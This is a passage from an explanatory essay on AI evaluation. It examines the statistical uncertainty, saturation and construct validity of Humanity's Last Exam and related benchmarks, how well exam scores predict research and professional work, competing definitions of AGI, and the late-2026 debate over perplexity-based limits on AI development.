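The four-point gap is therefore about 1.9 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, so Opus 5.5 is probably better at this exam, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 5% threshold. Rounding adds some doubt, because the unrounded gap could be anywhere from three to five points. The eight-point gap on the 500 knowledge questions is stronger evidence, at about 2.5 standard errors, though choosing the half with the bigger difference somewhat overstates its strength.

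This calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. Any question that both got right, or both got wrong, contributes nothing to deciding which is better. Only the disagreements count. Suppose Opus alone was right on b questions and Astra alone on c. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. A four-point gap on 1,000 questions means that b − c is 40, but b + c could take many values:

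| Questions with different results | Only Opus right | Only Astra right | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 (as if independent) | 245 | 205 | 1.9 standard errors |
| 300 | 170 | 130 | 2.3 standard errors |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 2.8 standard errors |

Strong models tend to fail on the same questions, so the true figure is probably nearer the bottom of the table. In that case, the two published scores would be fairly convincing. Readers can't do this calculation unless the tester releases the result for each question. Stanford's AIMS Lab has gathered these results for 19 models on 1,792 HLE questions, but 61% of the entries are missing. If the missing entries were random, any two models would have results in common for only about 270 questions.

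Scale AI ranks a model at one plus the number of models whose whole 95% range lies above its own, so the five models on its current HLE list that score between 44.3% and 46.5% all tie for second place. The rule requires a gap of about 3.9 points at that level, while an ordinary test of the difference would require 2.8, so the rule will sometimes rank two models equally when one is better. That seems acceptable because it discourages headlines about half a point. Tied models can also differ in calibration. Two of the five score 46.5% and 46.4%, but the first has a calibration error of 20 points and the second 51, so the first gives a much better idea of when to trust it.

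The margin of error doesn't account for wrong answer keys, leaked questions or a lenient judge, which can move a score by more than the margin. The reported margin can also contain clerical mistakes. In August 2025, Scale AI's leaderboard gave one model a score of 7.24% plus or minus 76 points, evidently because somebody had entered its calibration error, also 76, in the wrong column.

### When an exam is used up

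By the autumn of 2026, GPQA Diamond was clearly saturated and could no longer be used to distinguish the leading models. The top three results on Artificial Analysis are 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%, each with a margin of about 2.6 points because the test has only 198 questions. The first two belong to the same model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored slightly better at its second-highest effort setting than at its highest. Further testing is a waste of money when extra reasoning no longer helps and the ranking depends on one or two questions.

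A small gap between the top scores does not by itself show that an exam is saturated. On the original HLE, Artificial Analysis' three best results lay between 54.4% and 55.5%, a spread within the margin of error. But all three came from Anthropic, two of them from the same model, and by the audits' estimates a perfect solver would score around 82% to 85%, more than 25 points above the best result.

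An exam can also lose its power to separate the best models well before they reach the ceiling. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, examined this with item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In their version, the chance of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

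where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that the question gives about ability is a²p(1 − p), which is greatest when the model has an even chance. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time gives less than a fifth as much. Using the answers of 29 models to the text-only multiple-choice questions, Sharma and colleagues concluded that this part of HLE may be poor at separating the strongest ones. It is only about a quarter of the exam, and HLE-Diamond has no multiple-choice questions, so the finding is a reason to prefer the newer version.

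*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Artificial Analysis kept both HLE and GPQA Diamond when it rebuilt its index in January 2026. The firm dropped GPQA Diamond on 4 September, almost three years after the benchmark's release, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". On 27 October, 21 months after HLE came out, it replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond. Only GPQA Diamond was retired for saturation. The firm described the HLE change as an upgrade, and the leading scores are higher on HLE-Diamond than on HLE, so the new version can't have been chosen simply for being harder.

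Scores on HLE-Diamond's reasoning half will probably reach their ceiling before scores on its knowledge half. The top two systems both score 78% on the reasoning half, and if even 15% of its official answers are wrong, they can gain only seven more points. The best score on the knowledge half is 58%, which leaves more room for improvement.

Testers can keep an exam useful for longer by removing the questions that every leading model solves. In October, Artificial Analysis shortened CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, by dropping 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models also solve the 30 dropped problems, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. The gap looks almost twice as large on the shorter test, but it is between four and five problems on both. Removing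 easy questions saves money and makes a chart easier to read, but separating the leading models more reliably requires new questions that only some of them can answer.

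## What a high score shows about expertise

Claude Opus 5.5 answered 68% of HLE-Diamond correctly. Whether this shows expertise in any subject depends on the exam's construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures what its makers intend it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea to judge tests of traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Expertise cannot be observed directly either, so an examiner has to infer it from the answers.

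AI researchers often skip that inference. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report benchmark results as if these were the capabilities themselves, and treat a good score on mathematics problems as proof of mathematical reasoning. Written out in full, the argument from a high score to expertise in a field has five premises:

1. The official answers are right.
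2. The model had not seen them.
3. The questions represent the field.
4. Answering them takes the field's skills.
5. Those skills carry over to the work that experts do.

Wrong answer keys and leaked questions distort HLE scores, but they can't account for most of a 68% score. The other three premises would be in doubt even if the exam had no errors or leaks.

### Whether the questions represent the field

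HLE's contributors submitted hard questions of their own choosing, and the organisers kept those that the models of 2024 got wrong. Nobody started from a list of the skills that a working chemist, for example, needs. The resulting exam is 41% mathematics and has no open-ended problems, so it is an unrepresentative sample of academic work.

For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025), specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose research projects they cared about and divided each into recurring tasks. They then wrote or generated 1,125 questions tied to those tasks. GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis, planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from the finished product, but 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. An exam like Humanity's Last Exam would average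 both into a single chemistry score, which is of little use to a chemist whose project needs the second task.

An exam doesn't have to cover everything if models that do well on one task also do well on others, and there is good evidence that they do. *The Metanym Game* (2026) compared 12 models' scores on GPQA with their scores on a language game that has no answer key. The correlation was 0.98, and it stayed at 0.86 or above after allowing for measurement error. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and ratings of models' creative writing. An exam score therefore predicts a good deal about how a model will do on tasks outside the exam.

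The same correlations weaken the case for calling the score a measure of expertise. A valid chemistry test should correlate more strongly with other chemistry tests than with tests of something else, which psychologists call discriminant validity. If science scores correlate this closely with scores on a language game, they mostly reflect a model's general capability. The creativity study accounts for this by calculating how well MMLU-Pro alone predicts each writing score, then judging a creativity test only by how much it improves that prediction. HLE's organisers could similarly check whether a model's HLE chemistry score predicts its performance in chemistry research better than its HLE humanities score does.

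A correlation also reflects how the models rank, not the level they have reached. In a primary school, height predicts reading ability quite well because taller children tend to be older, but no child's height shows that they read like a professor of literature.

### Whether success takes the field's skills

A model can get a question right without the skill its author meant to test. It may remember one sentence from an old monograph, or reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Multiple choice can also make a model seem more or less skilled than it is. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) set data-analysis problems with and without answer options. On some kinds of task, models did worse with the options because they matched superficial patterns in them instead of analysing the data.

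Shortcuts such as guessing and recall explain less of the best recent scores. HLE-Diamond is not multiple-choice, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each answered 78% of its reasoning questions correctly. Guessing can't produce that score, and neither can recall if the questions are new and their answers have not leaked. A high score on the reasoning half is therefore fairly good evidence of expertise.

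A high score is much weaker evidence of expertise on the knowledge half. Answering the hummingbird question takes a single fact about a tail muscle. An anatomist's skill lies in discovering such facts by dissecting the bird and knowing what to look for, but a model that has read the right page can answer without that skill. A high score on such questions shows that the model remembers many facts, including obscure ones. That knowledge is valuable, but it doesn't amount to an anatomist's expertise.

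### Why exams work for people

Universities and professions rely on exams because people who do well on them usually also have related skills that the exams don't test. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, point out that someone who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, although it doesn't test whether they can counsel a nervous client or use judgement in an ambiguous situation.

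The exam can leave these things out because almost everyone who can pass it has learned them too. A law student learns the rules over several years, while also arguing with classmates, reading badly written letters and being wrong in front of a teacher. The student also arrives with ordinary adult skills, such as remembering yesterday's meeting and noticing when a story makes no sense. Examiners save time by not testing these skills, and the exam is still a good predictor because people who can pass it almost always have them.

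A language model reaches a high score differently than a person does, so the score doesn't guarantee that the model also has the skills the test leaves out. Riemer and Peter conclude that a machine's result on a human test measures "only performance on the test itself". They call it a category error to infer a human-like mind from a high score, like deciding that a calculator understands mathematics because it solves equations quickly. They add that developers now tune their models to rank higher on leaderboards, and that this tuning improves only the models' performance on the test.

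Their warning about untested skills is right, but their conclusion goes too far. If an exam score measured only performance on the exam, it would not correlate at 0.87 with creative writing. The calculator example also counts against their conclusion. People trust a calculator with long division, although nobody thinks it understands division, because engineers know how it works and can say in advance that the next answer will be right. Nobody can give that assurance for a language model, so a user has to test it on the task at hand. Riemer and Peter also advise people to write their own tests based on what they need done.

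Defenders of HLE can accept that advice and still want the exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* presents it as "a common reference point" for scientists and policymakers discussing how fast AI is advancing and what rules it needs. Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist who contributed questions, told Texas A&M University (2026) that understanding where AI falls short helps people build safer and more reliable technology. The *Nature* paper also calls HLE a "precise" measure, which is too strong for an exam with so many disputed answers. But the best score without tools rose from 8% to 57% in fifteen months, a change far larger than any of the known errors, and policymakers had good reason to want to know that. HLE works well as a reference point for such changes as long as its users remember how narrow it is.

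### What HLE's makers said it would show

The *Nature* paper on HLE claims only that a high score shows expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, not autonomous research ability or AGI. It explains that HLE consists of structured academic problems and doesn't test open-ended research or creative problem-solving. These limits are close to the ones critics want. Even so, the claim is slightly too strong, because "expert-level" implies a comparison with experts, and nobody has measured how experts score.

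The project's publicity made bolder claims. In its call for questions, the Center for AI Safety said the project would measure "how close we are to achieving expert-level AI systems", and it sent contributors to a website with "agi" in its address. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Express Tribune, that the project sought to determine when expert-level AI had arrived. When the first results came out, Scale AI wrote that the exam had evaluated whether AI systems had reached "world-class expert-level reasoning", and its research director suggested that the exam "might be the ultimate test". In the same announcement, Hendrycks spoke more carefully of "expert closed-ended questions" that models could not yet answer.

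The January 2025 preprint by Phan and colleagues already warned that a high score would not by itself show AGI, although it also printed a contact address beginning with "agibenchmark". The public saw the AGI branding more than the warning. In *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, McKenna (2025) reported Hendrycks's view that above 50% it would be safe to say humans had met their match "in this regard", then turned to AGI, with the clock "presumably ticking". Models have since passed 50%, but without a human score for comparison, that threshold has no particular meaning. Hendrycks's remark also applied only to questions like those in the exam.

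### Scores on research and professional tasks

The most direct test of the last premise is to compare models' exam scores with their results on real work, which psychologists would call a test of criterion validity. Song and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond but 60% to 75% on their research questions, depending on the field. They see this as a gap between knowing science and being ready to make discoveries, and say that exam success, like straight A's in coursework, doesn't make a great researcher.

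The gap alone is weak evidence, since one test can be harder than another. Some of the research questions were nearly impossible even for specialists without software, so expert level was below 100%. Changes over time are better evidence. GPT-5 was only marginally better than the earlier o3 on the research questions, and clearly worse in eight scenarios, although newer models were setting records in coding and mathematics. The researchers also had models carry out whole projects, proposing hypotheses and revising them after simulations or experiments, and the best model varied from project to project.

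More recently, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the same models on an exam and two research-style tests. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific computing tasks that an AI agent carries out from start to finish, and CritPt is the set of research-level physics problems.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 64 | 37 |
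| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 63 | 34 |
| CritPt, hardest 40 questions | 61 | 72 | 45 |

The exam correctly ranks Kimi well behind the other two. It doesn't show which of the two leaders is the better researcher, because their order is reversed on both research tests. Those reversals depend on about three tasks and four or five physics questions, so they may be due to chance.

The exam is a worse guide to other kinds of work. Kimi came first on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, despite being 31 points behind on HLE-Diamond. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the cheaper model, came first on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, though it trailed the leader by almost nine points on Scale Labs' list for the original HLE.

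*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 130 tasks written by professionals in healthcare and finance. A typical task would take a professional about 14 to 17 hours. Opus 5.5 also came first here, but it passed only 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

Those pass rates probably make the work look worse than it was, because an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion on an expert's list, and a typical healthcare task has about 48 criteria. A model that met each one 97% of the time, independently, would pass 23% of its attempts (0.97⁴⁸). Real mistakes come in clusters, since one wrong figure spoils several results, so the true share of criteria met is probably lower than 97%. Still, a model with a 24% pass rate could be producing mostly good work. Whether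 that is enough depends on the job, and it often won't be for a hospital or a bank.

How the agents failed is more informative about exams than their pass rate. Finley and colleagues describe agents that accepted a premise in the request that the records contradicted, or that carried a wrong input through an otherwise consistent analysis. Part of being an expert in an office is working out when the boss has asked for the wrong thing. HLE can't detect this weakness because contributors were told in the call for questions to provide all the necessary context and definitions, so a candidate can always trust the question.

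*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers more than 1,000 professional tasks in 55 subfields and was developed with over 250 industry experts. It argues that strong benchmark results have not led to much economically useful work in many professions, and attributes this largely to benchmarks that don't measure such work. On its hardest tier, the AI systems tested fully completed fewer than 1% of tasks on average. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported an overall success rate of about one in four. Both figures date from summer 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

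### Easy questions that models miss

The call for HLE questions gave contributors a rule of thumb that if a random undergraduate could understand a question, it was probably too easy for the models. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, consists of questions that are exceptions to this rule. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

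Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 such prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on whole families. The best of them reached 92.4% on whole families. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Independent mistakes would explain most of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four questions in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The families therefore show little inconsistency beyond what the single-attempt scores imply. The failure rate of 2% to 4% on questions that most people find trivial is surprising, because a person who can list the closed syllables of a psalm in Tiberian Hebrew can normally count mugs. This is at least a mild form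 of the broken association that Riemer and Peter warned about.

Two details affect how mild this result is. A question could start a family only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rate on everyday questions in general must be lower than the rate on this test. Rojas also reports that 316 of the prompts include an image and that errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, including misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. The result is therefore of little concern to a historian who gives a model typed documents, but it matters more to a radiologist, because a doctor who sometimes miscounts the objects in a picture is not an expert in reading scans, whatever the exam score.

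### Open problems that models solve

Conversely, AI systems can produce expert-level research and still miss many exam questions. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved conjectures that had been open for decades, as part of a release that covered 372 problems. Kelly and colleagues begin their paper with other recent advances, including AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Yet the best public model that month still missed about a third of HLE-Diamond, a combination of results that would be very strange in a person.

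The mismatch is partly due to the results coming from different models. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the 372 results, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the exam. The OpenAI model might score higher, but there are good reasons to expect a mismatch even within a single model.

Exam scores count a model's failures, while news about solved open problems leaves them out. If a model solved 50 out of 1,000 famous open problems, the public would hear about an astonishing list of achievements, but an exam made up of those 1,000 problems would report a score of 5%.

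In mathematics, a system can also check its own work. It can try a thousand approaches to a conjecture, discard those that Lean rejects and submit the one that passes. An HLE candidate has to commit to one answer and has no similar way to check whether the hummingbird's bone supports two tendons or four.

The exam also tests a lot that mathematicians never need. Opus 5.5 missed 22% of the reasoning questions and 42% of the knowledge questions, so about two-thirds of its lost marks were for knowledge. Mathematical talent can't supply the missing facts, and some of the other lost marks came from wrong answer keys.

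Doing well on Humanity's Last Exam is neither necessary nor sufficient for true intelligence. It isn't necessary because many people are intelligent, and none of them could do well on the whole exam. Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist who wrote one of the questions, expressed the common view that it is necessary when he called doing well "a necessary, but not a sufficient criterion" in a statement quoted by Live Science.

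Song and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale, with models succeeding in some research projects even though they had scored poorly on questions about the steps involved. A project gives a model feedback and another try, and one good molecule can make up for many bad guesses. A low exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't contribute to a field, especially one where a program or an experiment can quickly sort good attempts from bad.

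## Why no exam has become the agreed standard

HLE's makers have corrected and renewed their exam, but researchers, developers and governments still have no agreed test for expert-level AI, let alone for AGI. Better questions alone would not produce one, because people who use the term AGI disagree about how relevant academic knowledge is to it, and those who want an exam have never agreed on a passing score.

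### What people mean by AGI

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by level instead of asking whether they had reached AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises their "Levels of AGI" framework as separating depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). The depth scale compares the system with people. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "Competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The two higher levels are for systems that reach the 99th percentile and systems that outperform everyone.

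The DeepMind group rated ChatGPT as "Emerging" for general ability and "Competent" at a few tasks, such as writing short essays. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* mentions only the "Competent" rating and concludes that the framework placed existing systems below any level of AGI. Readers have therefore interpreted the framework differently, even though its published chart names examples. Academic questions could supply some of the framework's tasks, but the group named no exam and preferred tasks that people value in real life. An "Expert" rating also requires a percentile among skilled adults, which HLE can't provide without a human baseline.

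Hendrycks, whose organisation helped make HLE, has since co-written *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), in which exams like HLE have almost no part. The paper requires an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

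| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Science, social science and history are worth 6 points in total, and mathematics another 10. The sample questions are far easier than HLE's. One is to find the net force on a 2 kg object moving at a constant velocity (the answer is zero). GPT-5 got all 16 points, although it scored only 25.3% on HLE without tools. A model could therefore go from 25% to 100% on HLE without gaining any points for academic knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to describe one educated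 person, whereas HLE comes closer to sampling the combined knowledge of all educated people. GPT-5 lost the most points on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something and still know it days later.

The total also depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together so that one very low score greatly reduces the result. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in culture. Its ordinary average is 80 out of 100, but the paper gives a geometric mean of 6.3. A zero should make the geometric mean zero, so the figure of 6.3 implies that the calculation replaced the zero with about 0.0001, since (100⁴ × 0.0001)^(1/5) = 6.3. Using 1 instead would have given about 40. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores, because a system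 with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, credits this one with naming its human comparison group precisely. It also points out that the definition doesn't state whether an AGI need only answer when prompted, which is all an exam could test, or must also be able to pursue goals by itself.

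Economic definitions of AGI don't directly involve academic questions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so an exam score matters only if it predicts performance at work. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. This is a good argument against a profit threshold but not against the charter's definition, since an iPhone can't do most people's jobs.

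### Where to put the pass mark

People who forecast or bet on AI must specify in advance which result will settle a question, and exams are a convenient choice. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when "weakly general" AI will arrive. Among other things, a single system must learn an old Atari game and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university admissions test. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on that section, well above the mark. But the system's training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT papers, and outsiders can't check that for a model trained on much of the internet.

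One condition of a stricter Metaculus question is an average of 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in each of its 57 subjects. Models passed the 90% average in 2024, and few people took this as a sign of AGI. The minimum for each subject is harder to interpret. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, an audit that year, found faults in 57% of the virology questions it checked, so even a perfect virologist might disagree with the official answers often enough to score below 75%.

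Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, tested AI on his own exams. ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm, and in January 2023 he bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. Within about three months, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, with 73 marks out of 100. Caplan marked the answers himself, so the grade did not come from someone who wanted the AI to win. The speed of progress was surprising, but an A in undergraduate economics could not settle whether a model was an expert.

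Two similar-sounding pass marks on the same exam can also give opposite results. In a February 2022 forum post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, but both missed Problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule.

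Professional examiners have better ways to set a pass mark. In the widely used Angoff method, experienced practitioners estimate the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly, then add up the estimates. The method relies on their experience with barely competent people in their own field, such as nursing or aviation. It wouldn't work for HLE as a whole because nobody has similar experience with barely competent all-round academics. The 100-point mark for AGI has a related problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested ability, so many university graduates would presumably fail.

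### Tests that measure other things

ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The candidate works out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Ordinary people can take the test, which provides the human score that HLE lacks. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the second version, on which the average human participant got about 60%. The same model scored 48.4% on HLE without tools. However, ARC-AGI requires almost no knowledge, so it can't measure expertise in a subject such as chemistry. The third version uses interactive games whose rules the player has to discover.

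METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The result is easier to understand than a percentage, and it has no built-in maximum. In February 2026, METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because the set contained few tasks that were long enough, so this kind of test can run out of hard material too. The measure shows whether a model can keep a long job on track, which short questions can't show. However, programming tasks don't test knowledge of subjects such as Tiberian Hebrew, which an exam covers.

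Tests of professional work come closest to the economic definitions of AGI, but their results depend heavily on the rule for passing. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professional in 83% of comparisons. On DAYJOB, an attempt passes only if it meets every item on an expert's list, and the best model passed on only about a quarter of its attempts. A model that makes mistakes can easily do well on GDPval, because the human professional's work also contains mistakes, and still do badly on DAYJOB. Tests of professional work include untidy files and requests with false premises, which exams leave out, but they give little weight to subjects with few paying customers, such as palaeography and much of pure mathematics.

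The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, including academic exams, on one scale. It uses the same kind of formula that Sharma and colleagues applied to HLE, but estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It can therefore compare two models that took different tests, provided results from enough other models link the tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Its brief of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record.

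The index can outlast any one exam, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as old ones become saturated. But its single score leaves out detail that specialists need. A model could improve at programming, get worse at chemistry and keep the same score. The index also has no human score, and its points have no fixed meaning outside the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 144 may not be as large an advance as one from 160 to 174. Epoch AI found that progress on the index became almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that progress on METR's measure became 40% faster that October. These similar results are some evidence of a real acceleration, although both measures depend on which tasks researchers chose.

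### Who would set the standard

No organisation has the authority to impose one of these tests on all AI developers, in the way that aviation regulators can impose a test on pilots. Most of the organisations that make the tests also have a commercial interest in the results. Scale AI, which helped make HLE, sells data and evaluations to AI developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and built GDPval, Google DeepMind made Humanity's First Exam, and Alibaba audited the answer key of an exam on which its own models compete. These interests don't prove that a test is unfair, but they give rivals a reason to reject it.

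The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission use benchmarks to decide whether a general-purpose model is powerful enough for extra duties, but it doesn't name a benchmark or a pass mark. Its automatic trigger is the amount of computing used in training (10²⁵ operations), which officials can calculate without agreeing on what intelligence is. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. They did not publish a test for the panel to use.

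An outside evaluator also needs the right to publish what it finds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far current arrangements are from this. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept the right to remove confidential information from the report. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That may well be true, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

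Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. With several evaluators, any one of them is less likely to depend on the company's goodwill, but Anthropic would still be the host and could presumably end the arrangement.

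A government institute would be a more natural choice to run an expert exam. The UK AI Security Institute already runs academic benchmarks such as GPQA, along with its own security tests, and doesn't sell models. Such an institute could keep the questions private, pay for independent checks of the answers and test every developer's model under the same conditions. It would still have to disclose who wrote the questions, and other governments might not accept its results. It could make sure that the exam is fair, but that wouldn't settle the argument over definitions, because a fair exam doesn't necessarily measure AGI.

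### The dispute over perplexity

Choosing a common measure became urgent in November 2026, when OpenAI's leaders proposed using one to limit AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He considers better prediction the key to understanding AI progress because, in his view, modern AI methods are mostly ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict an enormous body of text.

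To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability p it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

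*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's perplexity measure, while the company's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity can't be less than 1, so these numbers must be losses, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the measure log-perplexity. If the losses are per token and use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 45%. With that seemingly small change, the models went from fluent conversation to solving open mathematical problems, and nobody could have predicted those abilities from the numbers.

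Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended this into a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". In their post, they didn't set the first limit, say who would check compliance or name a penalty.

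Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's capability index. The table adds the models' HLE scores without tools, taken from the exam's organisers and Scale AI's leaderboard.

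| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index | HLE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 5.4 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 8.0 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 20.3 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss but comes third on both the index and HLE, which rank the four models in the same order. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 points ahead on the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The lowest HLE scores are unreliable, partly because GPT-4o and o1 helped to filter the questions, but chance can't explain o3's lead. An expert exam therefore avoids Kaplan's main objection, since it tests the finished model and its scores reflect any training that improves the model's answers.

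Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models that predicted text equally well, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores did overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If leading private models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that they may not, especially if developers put all their effort into methods the limit still allows. Kaplan also raises this possibility and considers it a danger, because reinforcement learning may make models harder to align with human intentions.

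An exam also makes it easier to compare companies, because an outside tester can give every model the same HLE-Diamond questions. Each developer measures loss with its own code, so Kaplan's curve and OpenAI's can be compared only by how steeply they fall. Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into tokens differently and that OpenAI's sample of unseen text was small. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for measuring perplexity too (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026), so this problem looks solvable.

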